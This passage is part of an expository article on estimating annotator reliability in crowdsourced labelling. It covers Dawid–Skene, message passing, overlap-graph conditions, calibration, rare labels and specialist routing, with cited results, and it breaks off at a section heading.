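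Estimating a full confusion matrix for each annotator can improve accuracy. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared three ways of recovering the true label over 60 runs. Dawid–Skene, which estimates these matrices, was six to seven percentage points more accurate than majority vote and 3.9 to 7.0 points more accurate than a vote with one weight per person. Its advantage shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 points when no annotator was adversarial. Its advantage over majority vote grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when annotators missed positives more often than they raised false alarms, an imbalance that a confusion matrix can represent.

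### Too many unknowns per reviewer

With L labels, a confusion matrix has L rows of L probabilities, and each row adds up to 1. Each reviewer therefore has L(L − 1) unknowns, which is 2 for a yes-or-no question, 20 for five labels and 90 for ten.

A reviewer's items are also divided among the rows, so someone who reviews 50 emails with ten equally common labels provides only about five emails per row. Even if the organiser knew the true labels, an accuracy of 0.7 estimated from five emails would have a standard error of 0.20, compared with 0.025 for 333 emails. Not knowing the true labels makes the estimate worse.

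The CF dataset of tweets is an extreme case: the average reviewer labelled 3.73 items, choosing from five possible labels. *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) compares aggregation methods on it by macro F1, which accounts for both missed items and false alarms and weights every label equally. Dawid–Skene scored 0.734 and majority vote scored 0.810. On a companion dataset with 20 labels per item, Dawid–Skene scored 0.727 and majority vote scored 0.723.

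The simplest methods estimate one number per reviewer and ignore which errors each reviewer tends to make. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) lists several methods of this kind. WAWA weights reviewers by how often they agree with the current consensus, then recalculates the consensus. MACE assumes that a reviewer either gives the true label or produces noise. GLAD gives each reviewer an ability α and each item an easiness β, and sets the probability of a right answer to 1/(1 + exp(−αβ)).

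A second remedy is to keep the matrix but start from a prior, an assumption about what matrices usually look like. The imaginary answers in the email example are a simple prior. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used a prior that favours correct answers, with a weight of 2 for the right label and 0.5 for each wrong one. A reviewer's estimated matrix stays close to the prior when there is little data, and the prior hardly affects it when there are hundreds of items. That study had only two annotators, both AI models, and used 400 human-labelled items to start EM.

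The third is to let similar reviewers share data. Some methods look for communities of people with similar matrices. Chen, Feng and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding the Essence*, instead described everyone as a mixture of two "prototype" matrices, estimated from all the reviewers together. They tested their method, PTBCC, and ten others on 11 datasets, each with at least three labels:

| Method | What it estimates about a reviewer | Average accuracy |
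|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | nothing | 0.699 |
| Dawid–Skene | a full matrix | 0.705 |
| IBCC | a full matrix, with a prior | 0.693 |
| CBCC | a matrix similar to others in the same community | 0.680 |
| BWA | a single number | 0.713 |
| PTBCC | a mixture of two shared matrices | 0.747 |

Apart from PTBCC, no method in the table beat majority vote consistently enough to rule out chance. BWA had the best average of the single-number methods, but it did clearly worse than majority vote on two datasets. PTBCC's score comes from the settings that did best on these same 11 datasets, which inflates its score somewhat, but every other setting Chen and colleagues reported also scored above the ten competing methods. Using more than two prototypes lowered PTBCC's average.

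The Val5 dataset has 100 items, 38 reviewers and five labels. Dawid–Skene must estimate 760 numbers about reviewers from 1,000 answers, whereas a model with two prototypes and a mixing proportion for each reviewer needs only 78. Even so, Dawid–Skene got 41% of the items right, compared with 35% for majority vote and 33% for both IBCC and CBCC. A prior therefore does not guarantee an improvement, though the largest of these gaps is only eight items.

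### Message passing and its threshold

How many shared items are enough to learn who is reliable? For yes-or-no questions, *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* gives an answer for a method called message passing. Karger, Oh and Shah code the two answers as +1 and −1 and keep two running numbers for every reviewer–item pair. One, x, measures which way the item leans according to its other reviewers. The other, y, measures how reliable the reviewer looks on their other items. The steps are:

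1. Set every y to a random number with mean 1.
2. For each item i and reviewer j, add up the other reviewers' answers, each multiplied by that reviewer's y: x(i→j) = Σ A(i, j′) × y(j′→i), over reviewers j′ other than j.
3. For each reviewer j and item i, compare the reviewer's other answers with the way those items lean: y(j→i) = Σ A(i′, j) × x(i′→j), over items i′ other than i.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. Finally, add up all the answers to each item, weighted by y, and take the sign of the total.

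Here A(i, j) is reviewer j's answer on item i. A reviewer whose answers match the items' leanings gets a large y and so has more influence in the next round. Leaving out the pair's own answer prevents a reviewer from pulling an item towards their answer and then getting credit for agreeing with it.

With random assignment and many items, the method works when

(M − 1)(r − 1)q² > 1,

where q is the crowd quality. The threshold reflects a race between signal and noise. Each answer connects to M − 1 other reviewers of the same item, and each of them brings r − 1 other items. One round multiplies the average signal by (M − 1)(r − 1)q, and it multiplies the variance of the noise by roughly (M − 1)(r − 1). The square of the signal divided by the variance therefore changes by a factor of (M − 1)(r − 1)q² each round. If that factor is below 1, repeating the calculation makes the estimates worse.

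Below the threshold, Karger, Oh and Shah found that the error grew with each round, so it was best to stop after the first, which gives essentially a majority vote. They observed similar behaviour with other algorithms, including EM. These results are experimental, whereas they proved the guarantee above the threshold.

The minimum number of items per reviewer follows directly from the inequality:

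| Crowd quality (q) | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 3 | M = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 (as if everyone were right 60% of the time) | never | 627 | 314 | 158 |
| 0.16 (70%) | never | 41 | 21 | 11 |
| 0.30 (77%) | never | 13 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.64 (90%) | never | 4 | 3 | 2 |

In the earlier example of 1,000 emails with five reviewers each, a pool of 15 reviewers gives r = 333, which is enough for any crowd with q above about 0.03. With a pool of 5,000, r is 1 and the left-hand side is zero however good the reviewers are, so it makes sense to use majority vote. The formula assumes random assignment, and estimating reliability can fail with other patterns of overlap even when M and r are large.

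In a simulation with 1,000 items, q = 0.3 and M equal to r, the threshold was 4.33, and message passing began to beat majority vote at M = 5. The formula was less accurate for the 28 Mechanical Turk workers who compared colours on 50 items. It predicted that message passing would start to beat majority vote at about five reviewers per item, but this didn't happen until about eight. An organiser should therefore aim comfortably above the threshold.

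Far above it, extra items per reviewer help much less. Karger, Oh and Shah's sufficient number of reviews per item is proportional to 24 + 8/((r − 1)q). This factor is 104 when r = 2 and q = 0.1. It is 32 when r = 1 + 1/q and never drops below 24, so even unlimited items per reviewer would save at most another quarter of the reviews.

### One reviewer per item

When M = 1, reviewers share no items, and the only other label on each item is the classifier's. Suppose a reviewer matches the classifier on 74% of yes-or-no questions, and the two make errors independently. If the classifier is 90% accurate, the agreement equation gives the reviewer an accuracy of 80%. If the classifier is only 80% accurate, it gives 90%. The organiser can therefore use agreement with a better-than-chance classifier to rank reviewers who see similar items, but needs to know the classifier's accuracy to calculate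 theirs.

Lockhart and colleagues built a system on this kind of ranking. Each reviewer has a trust score,

trust = (labels that matched the classifier's) / (labels the reviewer gave),

and the classifier retrains only on feedback from people with high enough scores. One version requires a score above a fixed threshold, and the other requires a score above the average of all reviewers. The second version always rejects somebody, even if every reviewer is perfect, because the scores can't all be above their own average.

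Lockhart and colleagues tested both versions on 2,335 messages from four online newsgroups and 6,103 Reuters news articles in ten categories. In each trial, they split a dataset into ten parts and trained the classifier, a simple word-counting model called naive Bayes, on the true labels of the first part. The classifier then labelled the remaining parts one at a time, received feedback on each document from one of five simulated reviewers picked at random, and retrained after each part. They repeated each trial 100 times and compared the results with two benchmarks. One used all feedback, and the other used only feedback from reviewers known to be reliable.

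In the first experiment, some reviewers picked labels at random and the system used a trust threshold of 0.3. Accepting all feedback worked surprisingly well, and on the newsgroups a single random reviewer had almost no effect. Filtering clearly helped only on the Reuters articles when four of the five reviewers were random, and the improvement came in the later stages. On the newsgroups, the gain was within the margin of error. The number of labels may be part of the reason, since a random reviewer matches the classifier about 25% of the time with four labels, which is close to the threshold, but only 10% of the time with ten.

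Among four reliable reviewers, one confused reviewer, who followed a fixed but mistaken rule, did much more damage than one random reviewer. Filtering by the average score helped immediately, and on the Reuters articles it matched the benchmark that used information about which reviewers were reliable. On the newsgroups it fell short of that benchmark, and in a few repetitions it did worse than accepting everything.

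Lockhart and colleagues suspect that the classifier's early mistakes were to blame. Reliable reviewers disagreed with a classifier that was still poor, their scores fell below the average, and the system began to ignore them. The classifier then lost the corrections it needed, so the disagreement could continue through the later stages. The experiments with random reviewers included a burn-in period, in which the system treated every reviewer as reliable until after the third stage, and this improved performance. The experiments with a confused reviewer had no burn-in.

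A burn-in only helps if the classifier is good by the time it ends. If the classifier is right on 60% of documents, a reviewer who corrects every mistake gets a trust score of about 0.6, while one who approves everything gets a score of 1. A reviewer who never opens the documents also gets a score of 1 if the system counts silence as agreement. Filtering by the average would discard the corrections and keep the approvals. The simulation avoided this problem because its reviewers always responded to the true label and never simply accepted the suggestion. In a real system, scoring reviewers on some items whose true labels are known would be safer.

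### Whether the probabilities mean what they appear to mean

Dawid–Skene gives a probability for each label, which an organiser might use to decide which emails need another look. These probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the labels given a probability of 80% are right. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) tested calibration on 39 datasets labelled by people in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*. They grouped labels by probability and averaged the gap between probability and accuracy across the groups. The average gap was 12.0 percentage points for majority vote, with the share of votes as the probability, and 13.6 for Dawid–Skene.

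The two methods err in opposite directions. Vote shares tend to be underconfident. Suppose five independent reviewers are each right 70% of the time and both labels are equally common. A label with four of the five votes has a vote share of 80% but a 93% chance of being right.

Dawid–Skene tends to be overconfident, and shared errors are one likely cause. For five such reviewers, the model assigns a unanimous label a 0.986 probability of being right. In the earlier example, where 20% of emails have misleading subject lines, that probability is only 0.886. The average accuracy is the same in both cases, so the extra confidence comes entirely from treating the errors as independent.

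A simple correction is temperature scaling, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme without changing which label is most probable. In the same study, this reduced Dawid–Skene's gap from 13.6 to 5.9 points but majority vote's only from 12.0 to 10.6. Choosing T requires a set of items with known labels.

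Even a calibrated probability doesn't measure how divided the pool is. If Dawid–Skene gives "complaint" a probability of 0.43, that is the estimated chance that "complaint" is the email's true label, not the share of staff who would choose it. The model assumes one true label and treats every other answer as an error. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) ran Dawid–Skene on random subsets of 3, 5, 10 and 20 raters from two datasets with large panels, one sparse and one nearly complete. The model's probabilities diverged from the raw vote proportions. For subjective questions where the organiser wants to know how the pool is divided, the raw votes are the more natural estimate.

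### Rare labels

A reviewer's reliability on a rare label is hard to estimate because each reviewer sees few items with that label. If 4% of payments are fraudulent and each reviewer checks 25, a reviewer sees one fraudulent payment on average. The organiser can estimate how well that person clears legitimate payments but knows almost nothing about how well they catch fraud.

Singer and colleagues built a benchmark for rare labels that includes 16 two-label datasets. They measured recall on the rarer label, which is the share of items with that label that a method finds. They also introduced CC-Rasch, a method that, for each label, gives every reviewer a separate ability and every item a separate difficulty. PLAT is an older method designed for unequal label frequencies.

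| Method | All 16 datasets | At least 10 labels per item (11 datasets) | Fewer than 5 labels per item (2 datasets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.732 | 0.726 | 0.686 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.811 | 0.830 | 0.681 |
| GLAD | 0.720 | 0.732 | 0.524 |
| PLAT | 0.859 | 0.840 | 0.873 |
| CC-Rasch | 0.859 | 0.851 | 0.815 |

Dawid–Skene clearly outperforms majority vote when each item has ten or more labels, but has no advantage when items have fewer than five. GLAD performs worst when labels are sparse. It gives each reviewer a single ability parameter, so it can't represent someone who recognises the common label much better than the rare one. Two datasets are too few for firm conclusions about sparse feedback, but the results are consistent with there being too little evidence about each reviewer.

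The higher recall comes with more false alarms. On a dataset of product descriptions with three labels per item, CC-Rasch found 82.5% of the rare items with a macro F1 score of 0.707, while Dawid–Skene found 64.0% with a score of 0.843. PLAT found 88.9%, but its score was 0.567. Accepting more false alarms can make sense for safety inspections, where missing a defect is far worse than checking an item twice, but less so for routine email.

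### Testing the model against the data

An organiser can check whether the Dawid–Skene assumptions fit by simulating new labels from the fitted model and comparing them with the real ones. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) did this with roughly 4,000 dental X-rays, each checked for early decay by the same five dentists. The model reproduced how many positive ratings each dentist gave (p = 0.46) but not how those ratings were distributed over the X-rays (p < 0.001), because the real dentists agreed more than the model predicted.

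The basic model ignores differences in difficulty between items. Han and colleagues gave each X-ray a difficulty β, which they subtracted from the dentist's ability on the log-odds scale, and kept separate abilities for decayed and healthy teeth. This version passed both checks, with p-values of 0.47 and 0.22. They also count two more elaborate versions as passing, but each had a p-value below 0.05 on one of the checks. Models with difficulty but only one ability per dentist failed or did worse, so both features were needed to fit these data well.

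Adding item difficulty to the model is harder with sparse feedback because it adds at least one unknown per item. An item with three reviewers has only three answers from which to estimate both its label and its difficulty. If the check fails, the organiser should be wary of the stated probabilities, since some of the agreement between reviewers comes from the items themselves, but the estimated labels may still be right.

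Specialisation can do more harm. Gao and Zhou analysed a crowd in which half the reviewers are right 80% of the time on common items and guess on rare ones, while the other half do the reverse. Dawid–Skene estimates reliability mostly from the common items, so it rates the first group as reliable and the second as guessing. It then gives the first group most of the weight on rare items, where they are the ones guessing. Majority vote counts both groups equally, and its error falls exponentially as reviewers are added, while Dawid–Skene's can't fall that fast. A support team with many emails from accountants and a few from HR could run into the same problem, because Dawid–Skene fits one confusion matrix per reviewer for all items.

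## Assigning reviewers so that their reliability can be estimated

The threshold (M − 1)(r − 1)q² > 1 assumes that the organiser assigns reviewers at random, and real projects often don't. Accuracy depends on which reviewers share items as well as on the number of reviews. In the RTE dataset, 164 people judged whether one sentence follows from another. Each item had ten reviewers and each reviewer saw 49 items on average, so by the formula message passing should work if q is above about 0.05, as it almost certainly is for this crowd. Yet in tests by Ma and colleagues, message passing got 40% of the items wrong and majority vote got 10% wrong. Their own method, which allows for uneven overlap between reviewers, got 7% wrong.

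### What the overlap graph determines

The overlap graph links any two reviewers who share at least one item. For yes-or-no questions with one accuracy p per person, define a reviewer's skill as s = 2p − 1, which is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for a guesser and −1 for someone who is always wrong. With the agreement score of two reviewers defined as twice their agreement rate minus 1, the earlier agreement equation becomes

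agreement score of i and j = sᵢ × sⱼ.

Suppose Eve, Finn and Gita have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which give them skills of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Their agreement scores are 0.48 for Eve and Finn, 0.32 for Eve and Gita, and 0.24 for Finn and Gita. As with Ann, Ben and Cal, these three scores determine all three accuracies. The first step is to calculate the square of Eve's skill, which is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

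If Eve and Finn work only with each other, the organiser has only one number, 0.48, from which to estimate both accuracies. Accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 would produce it, but so would 0.98 and 0.75, or about 0.85 for both. More shared items would make the 0.48 more precise but wouldn't help the organiser choose between these pairs.

A ring of four has the same problem. Let Eve share items with Finn, Finn with Gita, Gita with Hal, and Hal with Eve, with no other overlaps. Two different sets of accuracies then give identical agreement scores of 0.48, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.48:

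| Reviewer | One possibility | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Eve | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Finn | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Gita | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Hal | 0.80 | 0.90 |

When Eve and Finn disagree, the first column favours Eve's label and the second favours Finn's, and no amount of data from this arrangement can settle which is right. The second column comes from multiplying Eve's and Gita's skills by 0.75 and dividing Finn's and Hal's by 0.75, so every product stays the same. The trick works because the changes alternate around the ring. In a ring of five, two neighbours would have to change in the same direction, which would alter their product. The organiser can therefore solve a ring of five:

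s₁² = (c₁₂ × c₃₄ × c₅₁) / (c₂₃ × c₄₅),

where c₁₂ is the agreement score of reviewers 1 and 2, and so on.

Ma and colleagues proved the general rule that, as the number of shared items on each link grows, an organiser can recover everyone's accuracy if and only if no connected part of the overlap graph is bipartite. A connected part is a set of reviewers who are linked to each other, directly or through others, and to nobody else. It is bipartite if its members can be split into two groups with links only between the groups, or equivalently if it contains no odd cycle, which is a closed loop through an odd number of reviewers. In a bipartite part, no method can recover everyone's accuracy unless the organiser knows something more about the reviewers.

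*Crowdsourcing with Sparsely Interacting Workers* (Ma, Olshevsky and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work, showed that one odd cycle per connected part is enough. Once the organiser knows the skill of one person in the cycle, they can calculate everyone else's by dividing along the links, provided that no skill is zero. A pool of 15 reviewers could therefore manage with 15 of its 105 possible links, and each item could have only two reviewers. With three or more reviewers per item, every item creates a triangle, so bipartite parts are no longer a problem, but separate parts and links with too few shared items can still cause problems.

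When each item has one reviewer and the organiser can compare that reviewer only with the model, the graph is a star, with the model at the centre and no links between reviewers. A star has no cycles, which is why a 74% agreement rate fitted both a 90% accurate classifier with an 80% accurate reviewer and the reverse. If two reviewers labelled the same batch, they would form a triangle with the model. But the calculation assumes that reviewers err independently of the model, so they should label that batch without seeing the model's labels.

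### Four designs with the same numbers

Suppose six people review 300 items, with two reviewers per item. Each person sees 100 items in all four designs below, so N, K, M and r are identical:

| Design | Links | Shared items per link | Can the organiser recover accuracies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three fixed pairs | 3 | 100 | No |
| One ring of six | 6 | 50 | No |
| Two separate triangles | 6 | 50 | Yes, if each group of three is better than chance |
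| Everyone works with everyone | 15 | 20 | Yes, if the six are better than chance |

The condition in the last column is the earlier assumption that reviewers are right more often than wrong on average. If the graph has several connected parts, this assumption must hold in each one, because the theorem of Ma and colleagues applies to each part separately.

A method that estimates reviewers' accuracies can fail badly if it wrongly assumes that most reviewers are right more often than wrong. In one simulation where most were wrong more often than right, a weighted vote that used the true accuracies mislabelled 3% of items. The method that had to estimate the accuracies mislabelled 97%, because it reversed nearly every answer.

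The theorem also extends to more than two labels if each reviewer has a single accuracy p and spreads errors evenly across the wrong labels. With L labels, the skill becomes (Lp − 1)/(L − 1). For full confusion matrices, *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) proved that overlaps between pairs of reviewers can determine the matrices under further conditions, for example when one reviewer is relatively well trained. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Ibrahim and Fu, 2021) relaxed these conditions. Its result roughly requires a specialist for each label, meaning a reviewer who recognises items with that label and rarely gives it to other items. Different reviewers can be the specialists for different labels.

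### Thin links

The theorem covers the case of unlimited shared items. With n shared items, an agreement score of c has a standard error of √((1 − c²)/n). For Finn and Gita, whose score is 0.24, this is about 0.10 even with 100 shared items. The triangle formula would put Eve's accuracy at 0.84 if their observed score were one standard error too high, and at 1.02, which is impossible, if it were one standard error too low. Because the formula divides by this score, an error of a given size changes the estimate more when the score is low.

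It is better to use all the links at once. Ma and colleagues choose the skills that minimise

Σ nᵢⱼ × (cᵢⱼ − sᵢsⱼ)²,

where nᵢⱼ is the number of items that reviewers i and j share. The weights matter because a score based on few items is noisier. In a simulation where skilled reviewers did most of the work, the method mislabelled 9% of items with these weights and 17% when every link counted equally. When guessers did most of the work, the error was 33% either way. Their bound on the error in the estimated skills gets worse as the weakest link gets thinner and as the graph gets closer to being bipartite.

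### Overlap in real datasets

Ma and colleagues report that each of the 177 workers in a dataset called Web overlapped with about 2.7 others on average, although tasks had between 3 and 20 workers. For RTE, they give fewer than 2.5. The RTE figure can't be a literal count, since sharing an item with nine other people gives a reviewer at least nine partners. The percentages that Ibrahim and Fu published are easier to interpret. They appear to count each reviewer's missing overlap with themselves, so the figures below leave those out:

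| Dataset | Reviewers | Pairs with no shared item | Average partners per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluebird | 39 | 0% | 38 |
| Dog | 52 | 12% | 45 |
| RTE | 164 | 91% | 15 |
| TREC | 762 | 97% | 26 |

Overlap can be uneven in small teams too. *IMA++* (2025) contains outlines of skin lesions drawn by 16 annotators, who worked in 57 different combinations. One annotator drew 2,319 outlines on images that nobody else outlined, 726 on images shared with one particular colleague, and 91 on images shared with that colleague and a third person. The 2,319 solo outlines add nothing to the overlap graph. A table of pairs can't show which images had three annotators, so *IMA++* uses an UpSet plot, a bar chart with one bar for each combination of people.

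An organiser can check an existing set of reviews in four steps:

1. Count the shared items for every pair of reviewers, and ignore links below some minimum.
2. Find the connected parts.
3. In each part, put one reviewer in group 1, that person's partners in group 2, their partners in group 1, and so on. If two linked reviewers end up in the same group, the part has an odd cycle.
4. Remove each reviewer in turn and see whether the graph falls apart.

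*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) applies similar checks to a graph of AI models, benchmarks and the software that runs the models. It warns that a prior can stabilise the estimates for weakly connected parts of the graph but can't provide evidence for comparing disconnected parts. The same applies to reviewers. Software with a built-in prior will report an accuracy for each reviewer in an isolated pair, but the prior determines how the two accuracies compare.

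### Random assignment with equal workloads

The design in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* is simple to carry out. The organiser writes each item's number on M cards and each reviewer's name on r cards, shuffles both piles, and pairs each item card with a reviewer card. Occasionally a reviewer gets the same item twice, and when the pool of reviewers is large, the expected number of these duplicates is about (M − 1)(r − 1)/2. With 1,000 emails, five reviewers per email and ten emails per reviewer, about 18 of the 5,000 assignments would be duplicates, and the organiser can swap those cards by hand. In a pool of 15 reviewers, duplicates would be common, so it is easier to draw five different people for each email, favouring those who have done the least so far.

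In the example where each reviewer gets ten emails, a reviewer has about 40 partners and usually shares only one email with each. No pair shares enough emails to measure their agreement, so the estimate has to combine weak evidence from many pairs. This works when the graph has good expansion, meaning that no large group of reviewers is nearly cut off from the rest. Sparse random graphs have this property. *Aggregating Crowdsourced Binary Ratings* (Dalvi, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2013) studies arbitrary assignment patterns and gives a bound on the error in estimated reliability that depends on the graph's expansion.

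The main drawback of capping workloads is that the organiser has to recruit more reviewers. The number needed is K = N × M / r, so a cap of 10 emails instead of 50 raises it from 100 to 500. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* adds that a cap can slow a project down, because a few eager workers would otherwise do a very large share of it. Some workers also stop partway through a batch, which the organiser can discourage by paying only for complete batches. The benefit is that equal workloads come close to the best error rate that any way of assigning emails could achieve with the same number of reviews.

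Unless reviewers are assigned equal workloads, the number of items each one reviews varies widely, and a few people account for most of the overlaps. In simulations by Dalvi and colleagues, the better of their methods consistently beat message passing as workloads became more skewed, so the choice of method can offset some of the harm from uneven workloads. On the RTE dataset, Ibrahim and Fu found that Dawid–Skene, starting from majority vote, mislabelled only 7% of items.

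### Rotating partners

Small teams often settle into fixed pairs, perhaps because two people share a shift. Rotating partners turns these isolated pairs into a connected graph. In a round-robin schedule, six people can each work with all five colleagues in five rounds. The schedule must include an odd cycle, because rotating only between two neighbours would produce the ring of six, from which reliability cannot be estimated.

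Rotating partners makes each comparison less precise. In the six-person example, moving from fixed pairs to a full rotation reduces the shared items per pair from 100 to 20. With 20 items, the standard error of an agreement score is around 0.2, so a team with few items may do better with fewer partners per reviewer and more shared items per pair. Rotation also takes some scheduling. Without rotation, the table of shared items has a few large numbers and many zeros.

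Software can handle the allocation. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (Cook, Vasilakes and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that distributes items so that annotators overlap, graphs their agreement, and ignores pairs whose overlap is below a chosen minimum. When annotators disagree on an item, the tool can pass it in rotation to others who haven't labelled it. In a project on how Chinese news stories are framed, the team used the tool's scores to replace one unreliable annotator with a more reliable one. Average agreement rose from 0.396 to 0.465, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. This increase is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the labels became more accurate.

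### Reviewers who work across teams

If teams must stay separate for most of their work, a few people can review items from several teams. These bridging reviewers connect the graph, so the organiser needs to assume only that the pool as a whole, rather than each team, is better than chance. They can also make it possible to estimate the reliability of an isolated pair of reviewers. If a bridging reviewer already belongs to a connected part of the graph with an odd cycle, sharing items with one member of the pair is enough. Otherwise the bridging reviewer must share items with both members, which creates a triangle.

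Ibrahim and Fu propose two such people, whom they call designated annotators. If X and Y are the bridging reviewers, the organiser can estimate the agreement score of two people who never shared an item. For yes-or-no questions with one accuracy per person, their formula reduces to

c(Finn, Hal) = c(Finn, X) × c(Hal, Y) / c(X, Y).

Putting Finn in both places gives the triangle formula for the square of Finn's skill. X and Y therefore form a triangle with every reviewer, as long as X and Y also share items with each other.

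This need not take much of their time. In a pool of 15 with five reviewers per email, an email reviewed by both X and Y has room for three other reviewers. X and Y therefore need to review about 217 emails together for each of the other 13 people to share 50 emails with both of them. Lack of expertise may be a bigger problem, because the calculation assumes that a bridging reviewer is equally accurate on every team's items. That is doubtful when the model's label determines which team sees an item.

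Bridging reviewers also have to be informative. Dalvi and colleagues give an example with two groups who review different items. Everyone in one group is always right, everyone in the other is always wrong, and the only person who reviews both sets of items guesses at random. The graph is connected, but the guesser's expected agreement score with everyone is zero, so the organiser can't tell which group is right. It is safer to have at least two bridging reviewers whose agreement with other reviewers is clearly above chance.

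Planning for bridging reviewers in advance is better than filling in missing overlaps later. The RTE dataset was collected without such planning, and half of the pairwise overlaps were still missing after Ibrahim and Fu applied their formula to it. Their method mislabelled 49% of items when none of the missing overlaps were filled in and 14% after the formula filled in some of them, compared with 10% for majority vote. Their experiments with designated annotators had enough labels for practically every pair to overlap anyway, so it is unclear how much bridging reviewers would help when overlap is scarce.

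The lack of a bridge shows up as separate connected parts. If there is only one, removing that person splits the graph.

### Trusted labels as anchors

A few items with trustworthy labels can replace the assumption that reviewers are better than chance. Without that assumption, a yes-or-no dataset has two solutions, each with every label the reverse of the other's. If one is right on 80% of items, the other is right on 20%. The organiser can label a few random items personally and keep the solution that matches more of those labels. In this example, the binomial formula gives a 0.942 probability of choosing the better solution with five trusted labels and 0.996 with fifteen. Each connected part of the graph needs its own trusted labels.

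Such labels become essential when reliable reviewers may be in the minority. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, consider raters who collude. If more than half are dishonest, they can behave exactly like honest raters but with the items shuffled, and the organiser needs outside information to tell which group is honest. Their method looks for large groups of raters who agree, then compares the groups with the organiser's own ratings of random items. To select the best share β of the items while losing at most ε in average quality, the organiser must rate on the order of 1/(βε²) items, ignoring logarithmic factors, regardless of the size of the pool. For β = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, that is 500 items before constant factors.

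Steinhardt and colleagues have the organiser rate the test items after the reviewers have finished. If reviewers can recognise them, they can be careful on those and careless on the rest. Test items with known answers also don't suit open-ended tasks, such as translating a paragraph, where several answers may be equally good.

The organiser can also use trusted labels to measure accuracy directly, in effect acting as a reviewer with a skill of 1. In a connected graph where everyone is informative, one known accuracy is enough to work out all the others, even if the graph is bipartite. With one reviewer per item, the organiser could label 100 random items and compare these labels with the model's. If the model is 90% accurate, this estimate of its accuracy has a standard error of 3 percentage points. Each reviewer's accuracy can then be worked out from their agreement with the model, provided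 that their errors are independent of the model's.

Trusted labels take expert time to produce, and any mistakes in them carry over to the estimates. Unlike a missing link, a missing anchor cannot be detected from the data, because both mirror-image solutions fit the reviews equally well.

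## When the model's label decides which team reviews an item

Teams can end up with no items in common because the company routes its mail by the classifier's label. Unlike the random draws that Lockhart and colleagues simulated, routing sends most emails to people who know the subject. But it reduces coverage, since the classifier's mistakes determine who gets a chance to correct them.

### What specialists are worth

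In *A Worker-Task Specialization Model for Crowdsourcing*, Kim, Lee and Chung (2021) drop the assumption that a reviewer is equally accurate on every item. For example, someone who follows baseball may know a lot about baseball players but have to guess about footballers. In their model, each item and each reviewer has one of d types. A reviewer of type w correctly answers a yes-or-no question about an item of type t with probability Q(t, w), which is at least one half.

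To see whether people behave this way, Kim and colleagues collected two datasets on Mechanical Turk, each from 50 workers. One asked whether the athlete in a photo was over 30, with 500 photos drawn equally from four sports. The other asked whether a film or series on Netflix came out after 2018, with 500 stills from four genres. Each worker answered 400 questions. Kim and colleagues then used the true answers to work out each worker's speciality. The shares of right answers for the athletes were:

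| Photos of | Football specialists | Baseball specialists | Soccer specialists | Basketball specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| football players | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| baseball players | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| soccer players | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| basketball players | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.95 |

Using the true answers to choose specialities inflates the diagonal a little, but it can't explain figures this high. Someone guessing on 100 photos of each sport would typically score only about 55% on their best sport. Knowledge of film genres overlapped more than knowledge of sports. On action titles, action specialists were right 95% of the time, romance and thriller specialists 82%, and science-fiction specialists 50%.

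In the athlete pool, a worker picked at random is right on about 60% of baseball photos. By the binomial formula, a majority of five such workers would be right on 69%, while one baseball specialist is right on 90%. Matching that specialist would take about 35 random workers from a large pool with the same mix.

Kim and colleagues' method doesn't need to know the specialities in advance:

1. Pick a random batch of items and have every reviewer label all of it. Sort the reviewers into d groups by how often they agree. This works if reviewers of the same type agree more, on average, than reviewers of different types.
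2. For each remaining item, ask the same number of people from every group.
3. Weight the groups. If the organiser roughly knows the item types, check how lopsided each group's votes usually are on each type. A group that is guessing splits almost evenly, so leave it out and take a majority vote of the rest. If the types are unknown, treat the group with the most lopsided vote on an item as the matching one. Its votes get a weight of 1, and all other votes get 1/√(d − 1).

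Suppose that on every item type at least a share δ of the groups is informative, meaning right with probability at least ½ + ε, and that the other groups guess. When the item types are roughly known and there are many types and items, the method reaches an error rate of α with

(1/(ε²δ)) × log(8/α)

reviews per item. The corresponding guarantee for majority vote grows as 1/δ². With four groups of which only one is informative, 1/δ is 4 and 1/δ² is 16. If reviewers outside their speciality still do better than guessing, though, majority vote needs a number of reviews of the same order as the best method, and sorting people into groups matters much less.

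On both Mechanical Turk datasets, the version given the item types made the fewest errors. The version not given the types beat every other method that didn't use them, including majority vote and Dawid–Skene. The datasets averaged between 16 and 32 answers per item, so these tests show the value of specialisation but not how well the method works with sparse feedback.

Routing aims to reduce the number of reviews. An organiser who knew each item's type beforehand could ask only the matching specialists, and the number of reviews would no longer depend on the number of groups. But in the email system, the type that determines who is an expert is also the label the company is trying to get right, whereas a photo's sport is visible to anyone and separate from the athlete's age. Kim and colleagues also ask every group about every item, so the right specialists still vote when the guess about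 the type is wrong. With routing, a wrong guess means those specialists never see the email.

### The emails that accounts never sees

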